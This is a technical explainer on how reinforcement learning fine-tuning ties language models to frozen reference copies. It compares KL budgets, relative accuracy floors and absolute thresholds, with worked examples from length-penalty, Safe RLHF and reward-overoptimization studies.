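# Reference-policy constraints in reinforcement learning fine-tuning: relative safeguards and absolute thresholds

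## Background: fine-tuning, the frozen copy and three kinds of limit

Reference-policy constraints tie a language model in training to a frozen copy of an earlier version of itself. They are used in reinforcement learning fine-tuning, where developers take a model that can already write and reason and train it towards a further goal, such as solving harder problems or reasoning in fewer words. This training can damage abilities that the goal does not cover. To guard against this, a developer can require the trained model to do about as well as the copy, require it to reach a fixed test score, or limit how far its output probabilities move from the copy's.

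### How the training works

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a model a policy and write it π_θ(y | x), the probability that the model with parameters θ gives response y to prompt x.

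Training repeats a short loop, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in detail. The policy receives a prompt and produces one or more responses, known as rollouts. A scorer then gives each rollout a number, the reward. For open-ended writing the scorer is usually a reward model, itself trained on human comparisons of responses; for mathematics it can be a program that checks the final answer. Finally an optimiser adjusts the parameters by the policy gradient:

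Δθ ∝ A · ∇_θ log π_θ(y | x)

The gradient on the right is the direction in parameter space that makes response y more likely. The factor A, the advantage, measures how much better the response was than average. The update makes the response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage A. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common choice for reasoning models, samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 rollouts are correct and the reward depends only on correctness, each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

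### A model trained to reason briefly

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and every token costs computation. An obvious remedy is to subtract something from the reward for length. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, did this with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. They trained it with GRPO on mathematics problems, 16 rollouts to a prompt, with the reward

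r = correct − 0.3 · length / 8,192

where "correct" is 1 or 0 and 8,192 is the maximum number of reasoning tokens. (A small bonus for proper formatting does not matter here.) They then measured accuracy, the share of sampled responses whose final answer an automatic checker marks correct, on four sets of competition problems.

| | Start | Step 400 | Step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, accuracy | 88.8% | 86.8% | 68.0% |
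| MATH-500, mean tokens | 5,553 | 3,279 | 561 |
| MATH-Hard, accuracy | 76.4% | 77.8% | 40.2% |
| OlympiadBench, accuracy | 55.3% | 54.2% | 32.5% |
| AIME 2025, accuracy | 30.0% | 30.0% | 0.0% |

For the first 400 steps, the trade-off between response length and accuracy looked excellent. After that, responses kept getting shorter and math accuracy fell. The same training with a reward only for correctness kept MATH-500 accuracy at 88.8% and still shortened responses by 26%.

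Putting the MATH-500 figures into the reward formula, using total tokens in place of reasoning tokens, gives an average reward of roughly 0.68 at the start, 0.75 at step 400 and 0.66 at the end. By this estimate, the final model scores worse than the original even on its own training reward, so the problem was probably not just that the reward valued brevity too highly.

Lee and colleagues trace the collapse to GRPO's normalisation. When every rollout in a group is wrong, their rewards differ only by length, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation inflates the difference. Two wrong answers of 500 and 510 tokens get advantages of +1 and −1, as far apart as a right answer and a wrong one would be. In a group of 16 the formula limits the advantage to about 4, so Lee and colleagues overstate it when they describe it as growing without bound, but it still pushes steadily towards shorter text.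 In their tests, a weight of 0.01 on the length of wrong answers led to collapse. Rewarding brevity only in correct answers helped, though one of two runs with that reward still fell to 59.6%. They tested one small model with very few repetitions, so the rate of collapse is unknown.

In other runs, the reward keeps rising while the model gets worse. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this "length collapse" in *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B with a length-dependent reward, its reasoning shrank towards just stating a final answer. It ended at 63.4% on MATH-500, compared with 78.2% when trained on correctness alone.

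Penalising length does not always reduce accuracy. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained models under length penalties of different strengths and found that accuracy often peaks at an intermediate length. On the AIME 2024 problems, their best length-penalised version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens, while the unpenalised version scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. NVIDIA's *DLER* (2025) attributes the accuracy losses to poor optimisation. With a better training recipe and a very simple penalty, cutting off long responses, it reduced length by over 70% and was more accurate than earlier methods. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), however, a penalty on whole-response length shortened responses by more than 56% on average but lowered accuracy on MATH-500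 by 3.9%.

Results for a single method can also differ. *ShorterBetter* (Yi, Wang and Li, 2025) rewards responses for being close in length to the shortest correct one in the group. It reports that responses from its 1.5-billion-parameter models became over 75% shorter, with accuracy slightly up on mathematics and slightly down elsewhere. *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the method on other training data, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell from 84.4% to 71.2% as mean length dropped from 1,869 tokens to 294. A length penalty may therefore shorten responses with little change in accuracy or make the model much less accurate, and the reward sets no minimum accuracy.

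### The reference policy

A floor has to be set against a standard, and the most convenient one is an earlier version of the model. The reference policy, π_ref, is a copy of that version, usually the model from which reinforcement learning started. Developers freeze the copy, meaning that the optimiser never updates its parameters. If it changed along with the policy, any ability the policy lost would soon disappear from the standard too.

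A training system can use the copy in two ways, which need quite different amounts of computing resources. The first is to feed the copy a rollout that the policy has already produced and record the log-probability the copy assigns to each token. Because the whole text already exists, this takes a single parallel pass. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* that a frozen model takes far less memory than the policy because it needs no gradients or optimiser state, and that developers often compress it further by storing its weights at lower precision. The copy must still be held in memory and process every rollout in full.

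The other use is to sample answers: the copy answers the same prompts and a checker scores the results. The copy generates tokens one at a time, so a response of 5,553 tokens takes about 5,553 sequential passes. Besta and colleagues note that generation need not dominate total training time, because a system can score finished responses while it is still generating longer ones. In a run like the one above, though, the imbalance between the copy and the policy grows as training succeeds, and by step 1,200 the policy's answers are a tenth as long as the copy's. A developer can avoid sampling the copy repeatedly by collecting its answers once, before training, and storing the scores.

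### Three limits

Write Acc(π) for the accuracy of a policy, averaged over prompts and over the responses it samples. The three limits are then:

- Absolute threshold: Acc(π) ≥ α
- Relative constraint: Acc(π) ≥ Acc(π_ref) − ε
- KL budget: KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ κ

Wu and colleagues state both accuracy limits as conditions on a problem whose objective is to minimise response length. (As printed, their threshold formula requires minus the accuracy to be at most α, which any model satisfies; their text makes the intended floor clear.)

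The third limit uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average of [log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)], with y sampled from π

The divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. If the policy typically gives its own responses twice the probability that the copy gives them, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. The divergence does not measure whether the responses are correct.

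In the run above, the model at step 400 scores 86.8% on MATH-500, so it meets an absolute threshold of α = 85%. It fails a relative constraint with the starting model as reference and a tolerance ε of one percentage point, which sets the floor at 87.8%. The model at step 1,200 fails both. The accuracies do not determine whether either model would exceed a KL budget.

The three limits also require different preparation. An absolute threshold requires a checker and a number that suits both the model and the problems. For a relative constraint, the developer instead decides how far performance may fall below the frozen copy's. The floor then depends on what the copy can do, so someone must run the copy on the problems and mark its answers. A KL budget requires the copy's log-probabilities and a limit in nats. It needs no checker or correct answers, so it works for tasks such as conversation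 where neither exists, but few people have any intuition for how many nats a model can safely move.

### Constraints, penalties and multipliers

All three limits are constraints, so a model that violates one is unacceptable however good it is in other respects. A penalty instead lets a gain in one respect offset a loss in another. Lee and colleagues tested a reward that penalizes length by 0.3 per 8,192 tokens, which means that cutting the average length by 273 tokens offsets the loss of one percentage point of accuracy. Cutting the average from 5,553 tokens to 561 therefore offsets a loss of about 18 points. The model in fact lost nearly 21, but a developer who chose this coefficient had already agreed to a loss of 18 for that reduction in length, even if they would have rejected it when asked directly.

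The two ideas meet in the multiplier, λ. To impose a floor on accuracy while shortening responses, a developer can minimise

average length + λ · (floor − Acc(π))

If λ stays fixed, the floor is a constant and drops out of the gradient. Training proceeds identically whether the floor is 60% or 90%, and the expression is an ordinary penalty. A primal-dual method alternates instead between updating the policy and updating the multiplier:

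λ ← max(0, λ + step size · (floor − Acc(π)))

λ rises while accuracy is below the floor, so accuracy has more weight in the next update. Once accuracy is above the floor, λ falls and training returns to shortening.

In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue, partly on practical grounds, that developers should prefer constraints to penalties whenever a requirement is non-negotiable. They trained a classifier that had to assign one class an average probability of at least 70%, and tried 20 penalty coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude. None hit the target. With an adjustable multiplier, 15 of 20 step sizes on the same grid did. They concede that a finer search might well have found a working coefficient, but each attempt requires a full training run.

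The other part is mathematical, because sometimes no coefficient gives the right answer. For example, suppose we want to minimise cos x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The solution is x = π/6, but the penalised function cos x + λ sin x always has its minimum at an end of the interval. When λ is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the limit. When λ is above 1, it is at 0, which satisfies the limit but makes cos x larger than necessary.

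Multipliers also cause problems. The simple update rule fails to converge on the same cosine problem without damping. In real training, the accuracy estimate comes from a small batch, so λ moves with the noise in that estimate. A limit that holds on training problems may also fail on new ones. Some methods don't use a multiplier, including Wu and colleagues' Constraint-Rectified Training, which switches between shortening responses and restoring accuracy.

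KL divergence usually enters training as a penalty, −β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with β set in advance. Because β is fixed, the penalty grows in proportion to the divergence. This discourages the model from moving away from the frozen copy but sets no maximum on how far it can move.

### The frozen copy and the previous iterate

Many training algorithms also compare the current policy with an earlier one, π_old, which is easy to confuse with the reference policy. In Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and its relatives, including GRPO, the policy produces a batch of rollouts and the optimiser then takes a few steps on that batch, typically one to four. π_old is the policy that produced the batch. For each token, the algorithm computes the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under π_old, and clips this ratio to a narrow interval around 1. *Proximal Policy Optimization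 Algorithms* (2017) explains that clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio outside the interval.

Yi and colleagues set the interval at 0.8 to 1.2. If a token in a good response had probability 0.10 when the policy sampled it, the objective stops rewarding increases beyond 0.12. For the next batch, π_old becomes the latest policy and the ceiling rises to 0.144. Because clipping limits the change per batch but not the total change, the probability can reach 0.62 after ten batches in the same direction.

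The standard GRPO objective includes both comparisons, with π_old in the clipped ratio and π_ref in the KL penalty. Wang and colleagues set the KL weight to zero, which removes the frozen copy from their training but leaves the clipping in place. Yi and colleagues use one symbol for both policies and describe their "frozen reference policy" as usually a copy of the model from a few gradient updates earlier. A copy that recent is a previous iterate, so staying close to it does not protect against slow decline.

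The same weakness affects safeguards that measure accuracy directly. Lee and colleagues' remedy for collapse eases the pressure for brevity whenever average accuracy drops by two points or more over a 100-step window. It worked well in their experiment, where the model finished at 88.4% on MATH-500 with 62% fewer tokens. But the remedy compares the model only with its own recent past, so a model losing 1.9 points every 100 steps would never trigger it. Over 1,200 steps, that model would lose almost 23 points, more than the collapsed run did. If the same two-point tolerance were measured from a frozen copy, the model would exceed it shortly after step 100.

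## Why fixed accuracy and score thresholds are hard to set

A standard that moves with the model cannot detect a slow decline. The simplest fixed standard is a minimum accuracy α, say 80%, with the developer minimising average length subject to Acc(π) ≥ α. But α is hard to choose. Wu and colleagues think choosing it before training is often impractical, so they measure accuracy against a frozen copy of the model instead.

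### Feasibility and slack

A policy is feasible if it satisfies the constraint. When the accuracy threshold α is higher than any accuracy the model can reach, no policy is feasible and the problem has no solution. When α is barely reachable, the only feasible policies may be ones that reason at length, which leaves little room to shorten the reasoning. When α is low, training can lower the model's accuracy to α before the constraint has any effect. The gap between the model's accuracy and α is called slack.

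When the threshold is infeasible, the primal-dual update keeps raising λ, and training continues without an error. For example, if a model is stuck at 24% accuracy under a threshold of 80%, with a step size of 0.1 and length rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, as Wu and colleagues do, λ is above 50 after 1,000 updates. One percentage point of accuracy then counts for as much as half the range of lengths, so a run meant to shorten responses has in effect become ordinary accuracy training.

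While accuracy is above α, λ stays at zero and the optimiser cuts length with no penalty for lost accuracy. Once accuracy drops below α, λ has to grow from zero, and accuracy can fall well below α in the meantime. Wu and colleagues warn that, in extreme cases, this leads to length collapse.

A single threshold can produce both failures in one model. Wu and colleagues measured the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on six sets of math problems before any training for brevity. The table compares those accuracies with an 80% threshold and with the floor that a relative constraint would set at a tolerance of one point.

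| Test | Untrained accuracy | Slack at α = 80% (points) | Relative floor, ε = 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT Math | 99.0% | +19.0 | 98.0% |
| GSM8K | 92.2% | +12.2 | 91.2% |
| MATH-500 | 85.6% | +5.6 | 84.6% |
| AMC 2023 | 69.4% | −10.6 | 68.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 24.4% | −55.6 | 23.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 24.0% | −56.0 | 23.0% |

The model could lose 12 points on GSM8K without breaching the threshold, which would mean failing about 160 more of the 1,300 test problems and raising its error rate from 8% to 20%. On AIME 2024, it would have to more than triple its accuracy to comply. None of the six shortened versions that Wu and colleagues tested, including their own, improved on the untrained model on that test, so in practice this model can never meet the threshold.

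Averaging the tests does not help much. The six accuracies average 65.8%, so a threshold of 80% on the average is also too high to meet. If the developer lowers it to 60%, the model could get every AIME problem wrong and still pass with an average of 61.7%. A relative constraint on the average has a milder version of the same weakness, because a one-point tolerance would allow AIME accuracy to fall by six points if nothing else changed.

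A developer could set a separate α for each test, but those thresholds would suit only one model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a smaller reasoning model, starts at 84.4% on GSM8K. Qwen3-4B starts two points above a 90% threshold, while the smaller model starts more than five points below it.

Accuracy figures may not even carry over between laboratories. On OlympiadBench, Wu and colleagues report 13.3% for the untrained DeepSeek model. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 43.5% for the same model on a test of the same name. Because both groups started from the same published model, the 30-point gap presumably comes from differences in which problems they included, how their checker read the answers, or how many tokens they allowed. The untrained model would already meet a 40% threshold under the second procedure but fall far short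 of it under the first. A relative constraint avoids most of this problem because the frozen copy goes through the same procedure as the policy.

A developer can set α a little below the starting model's measured score, but this is a relative constraint because it requires running the reference policy and choosing a tolerance.

### One threshold for every question

Gao and colleagues nevertheless built a successful method on an absolute threshold. Their algorithm, PALU (performance-aware length updating), gives each training question q its own token budget L and cuts off any response that exceeds it. The formal problem is to minimise L subject to

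R(θ, L, q) ≥ C

where R is the expected reward on that question, here the share of correct responses, and C is a threshold common to all questions. They set C to 0.8.

Every question starts with a budget of 16,000 tokens. After the first pass through the data, the algorithm checks what share of the model's attempts at each question were correct in the previous pass. If the share is at least the threshold C, the budget shrinks. In the main experiment, it shrinks by the difference in length between the longest and the median correct response, so questions whose correct responses vary widely in length get larger cuts. If the share is below C, the budget returns to 16,000. GRPO trains the model to answer correctly within the current budgets.

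This design makes an infeasible threshold much less harmful. A question that the model can never solve 80% of the time keeps its full budget, and the algorithm can still shorten the answers to easier questions. With the DeepSeek model, average accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 48.6% to 56.2% while mean length fell from 10,280 tokens to 3,537. Accuracy fell on one of the five, Minerva-Math, from 26.0% to 24.2%. Gao and colleagues also kept C at 0.8 for models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, on mathematics, logic and science questions, and report gains throughout.

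That is evidence against the view that every model needs its own threshold, though two features of the experiments made the choice easier. The main training set came from a collection that already excluded questions that were too easy or too hard, so few questions lay far from the threshold in either direction. The threshold is also coarse, because the model answers each question eight times per pass and its score can only be a multiple of one eighth. Six correct answers make 75% and seven make 87.5%, so a threshold of 0.8 requires at least seven correct answers, as would any C from 0.76 to 0.87. Chance also affects the result, since a question with a true success rate of exactly 80% meets the threshold only about half the time.

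PALU still allows some loss of accuracy on questions the starting model solved every time. A score of eight correct answers out of eight can drop to seven, and the budget will keep shrinking. Gao and colleagues varied the size of the budget cuts and found that larger cuts shortened responses faster, with a small loss of accuracy. They did not vary the threshold C, so how much a different value would change the results is unknown.

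### Why comparison data leave scores without a zero

Accuracy has a natural scale, on which zero means that every answer is wrong. A reward model's scores have no fixed zero point, because the model learns them from comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

The usual statistical model for these comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, says that a response y₁ beats a response y₀ with probability

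P(y₁ beats y₀ | x) = σ(g(x, y₁) − g(x, y₀)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here g is the score that training has to find. Adding an amount f(x) that depends only on the prompt raises both scores in the formula equally, so their difference and every predicted probability stay the same. The old and new scores therefore fit the comparisons equally well, and more comparisons cannot distinguish them. The data determine how responses to the same prompt score relative to each other, but do not determine the overall level of scores for each prompt.

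Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, draw the consequence for constraints. An absolute threshold requires the policy's average score to reach some number b̄. If the scores shift by f(x), the average moves by the average of f, and a policy that failed may now pass. They prefer to require a margin b over the reference policy:

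E_π[g] − E_ref[g] ≥ b

E_π is the average score of the policy's responses, and E_ref is the average score of the reference's responses to the same prompts. The shift changes both averages by the same amount, so it cancels in their difference.

Suppose there are two prompts, and that a second reward model gives every response to prompt B four points more than the first one does:

| | First reward model | Second reward model |
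|---|---|---|
| Policy, prompts A and B | 2 and −1 | 2 and 3 |
| Reference, prompts A and B | 1 and −3 | 1 and 1 |
| Policy average | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Reference average | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Margin | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The two reward models agree on every possible comparison, but under a threshold of b̄ = 1, the policy fails with the first and passes with the second. The margin is 1.5 with both. It can also be interpreted in terms of human preferences, because a response that scores 1.5 higher than another on the same prompt should win σ(1.5), or about 82%, of comparisons.

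A developer can find a score threshold that works for a particular trained reward model. That threshold may stop working if the developer retrains the model, because the training comparisons don't fix the absolute level of its scores. A change in the mix of prompts can also move the average score even if the policy stays the same. These problems don't apply to accuracy, where the case against absolute thresholds depends only on feasibility and slack.

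### Turning a threshold into a margin

Once the reference's average score is known, the two forms are interchangeable. Huang and colleagues give the conversion:

b = b̄ − E_ref[g]

The reference's average score under the first reward model above is −1, so a threshold of 1 is the same requirement as a margin of 2 over the reference. A relative constraint with tolerance ε corresponds to a margin of b = −ε. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, a tolerance of one point and a threshold of 91.2% accept the same models and are equivalent for optimisation.

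So a relative constraint differs from an absolute threshold in what the developer must know in advance, not in how strict it is. To choose the threshold b̄ well, the developer has to know what the scores mean and what the model can achieve, but choosing a margin requires neither. The conversion between a margin and a threshold also holds only for a fixed set of prompts. If the training data shift from GSM8K towards AIME problems, the reference copy's accuracy drops and the relative floor drops with it, while a threshold of 91.2% stays the same and becomes unreachable.

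A relative constraint with any positive tolerance is always feasible, because the reference policy itself satisfies it. Huang and colleagues lose this guarantee because they want safety to improve and so set positive margins. They therefore have to assume that some policy exceeds the required margin on every constraint. Their method first calculates the best multiplier from stored responses of the reference, then trains the model once with that multiplier fixed. The method needs this assumption because no finite best multiplier exists if no policy can satisfy the constraint.

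They give another practical reason for using margins. Comparisons show differences directly, so a margin lets them train from human preference data without a separate reward or safety model. They describe doing this with a threshold as intractable.

### Giving the score a zero: Safe RLHF

Another solution is to collect data that do fix the level. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) aimed to make a chat model more helpful while limiting harmful responses. They trained a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, which gives more harmful responses a higher cost. Their annotators compared pairs of responses and also labelled each response safe or unsafe. A response counted as safe only if it raised no concern in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech or financial crime.

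The cost model's training loss applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the comparisons and adds a term for the labels. This term is low when unsafe responses have positive costs and safe ones have negative costs. Dai and colleagues interpret it as a comparison with an imaginary response that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. Every prompt has such a response, so adding f(x) to the costs now makes the fit worse. A cost of 0 means roughly that an annotator is as likely to call the response unsafe as safe. At a cost of −3, the implied probability of "unsafe" is σ(−3), or about 5%.

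Ideally, Dai and colleagues would keep the cost of every response to every prompt at or below zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so they limit the average instead:

average cost ≤ −d

An average guarantees less than the 5% figure suggests. If four fifths of responses had a cost of −6 and the other fifth were plainly harmful, with a cost of +9, the average would still be −3.

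They trained in three rounds, with new data and a new cost model each time, and set the limit at 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. The costs of the starting model's responses were split almost evenly around zero, so the model, Alpaca-7B, had to improve somewhat to meet a limit of 0. After the first round, costs had fallen clearly, and the model would probably have met the same limit without further improvement. They therefore had to reset the absolute limit as the model improved, and the −3 in the third round applied to a different cost model from the −3 in the second.

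By the end, the share of harmful responses on Dai and colleagues' evaluation prompts had fallen from 53.1% to 2.5%. It is unclear how much the exact limit mattered, because the rounds also differed in their data and other settings. Dai and colleagues found that their adjustable multiplier balanced helpfulness and harm better than seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100, but they did not compare different cost limits. The experiment does show why someone might want an absolute limit, because a requirement to be no worse than Alpaca-7B would have allowed harmful responses to about half of these prompts.

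Later work has largely kept the form. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) restates it with a "predefined safety threshold" d, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) does so with a threshold τ. The original formula limits the average cost to −d, but the 2025 restatement limits it to d, so a value of 3 is strict in the original and lax in the restatement. Some of the successors listed in the 2026 paper replace the average, for instance with a requirement that the policy be safe with high confidence.

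### Proxy points

Thresholds can also mark the point where a reward model stops being useful. A reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy that pushes the score high enough usually produces worse text. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) use the term "proxy point" for the score at which quality begins to fall. They aim to bring each reward up to its proxy point and hold it there.

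They studied GPT-2, a small early language model, on the task of writing the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward, METEOR, measured overlap in wording with the line a person had written. The other measured whether the new line had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. They judged overall quality by averaging several other measures of text quality and diversity, instead of using human ratings. When they trained on either reward alone, this quality score rose and then fell.

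The two proxy points found this way were wrong for training on both rewards together, because the rewards are correlated and raising one changes the point at which the other becomes harmful. Moskovitz and colleagues fitted a surface to the quality scores from all their runs and used its highest point to set a different pair of thresholds, which gave better results. This took ten training runs and repeated measurements of quality.

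Their best method kept the policy as close as possible to the starting model while requiring both rewards to equal their thresholds. They also tested thresholds 10% lower and 10% higher. With the lower thresholds, quality rose faster at first but levelled off at a lower level. Quality also ended up lower with the higher thresholds, because training pushed the rewards past the point where they were informative. A 10% error is large here because, in the runs trained on METEOR alone, quality rose and fell within a score range of roughly 0.18 to 0.23.

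A version that needs less training searches for the thresholds during a single run. It trains to one pair of thresholds, measures quality, and uses the Nelder-Mead method, a gradient-free search procedure, to pick the next pair. This matched the strong results with roughly a fifth of the total training steps, although Moskovitz and colleagues caution that the range of workable thresholds was small, so the search may have started close to a good answer. Either version needs some access to the true measure of quality, which for most chat models means paying people to rate responses.

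A frozen copy would help little in finding the proxy point. Its score shows where the policy started, but the proxy point depends on how far above that score the reward model can be trusted. A developer could write the proxy point as a margin over the reference score, but would need the same experiments to find that margin.

A single cut-off is also unlikely to suit every response. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* that a maximum reward keeps the policy needlessly close to its starting point. In their tests, the reward model agreed with a stronger "gold" model in 76% of comparisons when responses contained only tokens supported by the reward model's training data, but in only 58% when responses contained unsupported tokens. A threshold therefore treats two responses with the same high score alike, even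 if the score is trustworthy for one and nearly worthless for the other. Their method penalises unsupported tokens instead of capping the score.

### Minus 12 and minus 0.5

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) makes the most optimistic case for fixed score thresholds. It draws on the economist Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, in which people often pursue one main goal and want everything else to be good enough. Its method, SITAlign, works while the model is answering and doesn't change the model's weights. At each step it takes the ten most likely next tokens, estimates the rewards each would lead to, and shifts the probabilities towards the main reward while keeping the other rewards above their thresholds.

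To find a threshold for harmlessness, the researchers sampled responses from a 7-billion-parameter model, divided the reward model's range of −36 to 0 into six equal bins, and had GPT-4 judge the responses in each. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the responses scoring −12 or higher to be harmless. On this basis, the researchers say choosing a threshold is "not particularly challenging in practice for a given reward model".

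In a second experiment, with a different model, different prompts and humour as the secondary goal, the threshold corresponding to −12 was −0.5. The two reward models have unrelated scales, so neither threshold could have been predicted from the other, and each new reward model needs its own round of sampling and judging. The procedure also locates −12 only coarsely, because the bins were six points wide. Precision may not matter much at the upper end, where raising the threshold further brought little gain on the secondary goal, though it did make the responses less helpful.

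The thresholds −12 and −0.5 are comparable because, with either one, GPT-4 rated SITAlign's responses at least as good as the baseline model's, on harmlessness or on humour, in half of all comparisons. The researchers used this 50% rate as their common standard across experiments. The rate compares the two models' answers to the same prompts, so it doesn't depend on where a reward model's zero lies.

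## Reference accuracy as a fixed penalty: O1-Pruner and AdaptThink

A relative constraint doesn't require the developer to choose a threshold, but it still has to be built into training. Two methods from 2025, O1-Pruner and AdaptThink, start by requiring the trained model to be at least as accurate as a frozen copy of the starting model. Both then add this requirement to the reward with a fixed weight. The copy's accuracy becomes a constant in the reward, so it doesn't affect which policy scores best, and how much accuracy the model can lose depends on the weight.

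### O1-Pruner

In *O1-Pruner*, Luo, Shen and colleagues (2025) first checked whether long reasoning was necessary. They sampled solutions from two open reasoning models, 512 for each of 64 mathematics problems, and sorted each problem's solutions into four groups by length. Marco-o1's accuracy fell steadily from 81.1% in the shortest group to 75.3% in the longest. QwQ-32B's accuracy showed no clear trend, with 44.9% in the shortest group and 45.3% in the longest.

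Their formal problem is to maximise the average of

L(y′) / L(y) − 1

subject to Acc(π) ≥ Acc(π_ref). Here y is a response from the policy, y′ is a response from the copy to the same prompt, and L counts tokens. The expression is 0 when the two are equally long and 1 when the policy's response is half as long.

Before training, Luo and colleagues sample K solutions to each problem from the copy (16 for Marco-o1 and 12 for QwQ) and record their mean length L_ref(x) and their accuracy Acc_ref(x). They then add the constraint to the objective with a weight λ, which gives each response the reward

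L_ref(x) / L(y) − 1 + λ · (correct(y) − Acc_ref(x))

where correct(y) is 1 or 0. Suppose the copy averages 1,000 tokens on a problem and solves it 75% of the time, and λ is 2, the value Luo and colleagues preferred. A correct response of 500 tokens earns 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. A wrong response of 250 tokens earns 3 − 1.5, which is also 1.5. The length term has no upper limit, so a wrong answer can always earn more than a correct one if it is short enough.

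Luo and colleagues also save computation by training on the stored solutions instead of having the policy generate new ones. The loss multiplies each reward by the ratio of the solution's probability under the policy to its probability under the copy, and clips the ratio as PPO does.

### AdaptThink

*AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) treats brevity as a choice between reasoning and not reasoning. Its models normally write their reasoning, a marker that ends it, and then a solution. If the marker is the first token, the model goes straight to the solution. In a pilot with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, skipping the reasoning was about as accurate as reasoning on the three easiest of the five difficulty levels in MATH-500.

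The objective is therefore to maximise the probability of skipping, subject to the same constraint that accuracy must not fall below the copy's. Zhang and colleagues add the constraint with weight λ, divide everything by λ and write δ for 1/λ. The reward becomes

δ · skip(y) + correct(y) − Acc_ref(x)

where skip(y) is 1 if the response skips the reasoning and 0 otherwise. They estimate Acc_ref(x) from 16 responses per problem, sampled before training, and set δ to 0.05, which corresponds to λ = 20.

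The starting model almost never skips its reasoning, so ordinary sampling would give it no examples of skipping to learn from. AdaptThink therefore forces half of the training rollouts to begin with the marker and the other half to begin with a word that usually opens the reasoning. A probability ratio in the loss corrects for these forced openings. AdaptThink uses no KL penalty.

Neither method divides by a group's standard deviation, so both avoid the inflation of small reward differences that Lee and colleagues blamed for length collapse under GRPO. If the reference copy averages 1,000 tokens, the O1-Pruner rewards for two wrong answers of 500 and 510 tokens differ by only 0.04.

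### Why the copy's accuracy drops out

Averaged over prompts and responses, O1-Pruner's reward is

average of [L_ref(x) / L(y) − 1] + λ · Acc(π) − λ · Acc(π_ref)

The last term doesn't depend on the policy, so the objective reduces to a weighted sum of brevity and accuracy, as it does with any floor under a fixed multiplier. The same is true of AdaptThink.

The term also disappears from the expected gradient. For a given prompt, subtracting a constant c from every reward changes the expected update by −c times

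Σ_y π_θ(y | x) · ∇ log π_θ(y | x) = ∇ Σ_y π_θ(y | x) = ∇ 1 = 0

The first step uses the fact that π · ∇ log π equals ∇π, and the second uses the fact that the probabilities of all responses sum to 1. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a constant a baseline. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that a baseline doesn't change the expected gradient, only the variance of the gradient estimate, and *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) makes the same point for language models. Luo and colleagues compare the way they average the copy's results to policy gradient methods with a baseline.

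O1-Pruner samples from the copy instead of the policy, but this doesn't change the conclusion about the term. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) note in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* that weighting each complete response by its probability ratio recovers the ordinary gradient in expectation, so the derivation still holds as long as nothing clips the ratio.

Because of the cancellation, the gap in the accuracy term between a correct and a wrong answer is the same on easy and hard problems. This undermines one of Luo and colleagues' explanations of their method. They argue that a correct answer adds little reward on an easy problem, which pushes the model toward shorter solutions, and more on a hard one, which pushes it toward correctness. With λ = 2, if the copy solves a problem 90% of the time, the accuracy term is 0.2 for a correct answer and −1.8 for a wrong one. If the copy solves it 10%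 of the time, the values are 1.8 and −0.2, so the gap is 2 in both cases.

The copy's accuracy can act as a floor only if training changes when the policy falls below it, as in primal-dual methods and Constraint-Rectified Training.

### How much accuracy δ gives up

Suppose an AdaptThink model solves a problem 90% of the time when it reasons and 86% of the time when it skips. With δ = 0.05, the average advantages are:

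| Copy's accuracy | Skipping | Reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.41 | +0.40 | +0.01 |
| 90% | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| 100% | −0.09 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

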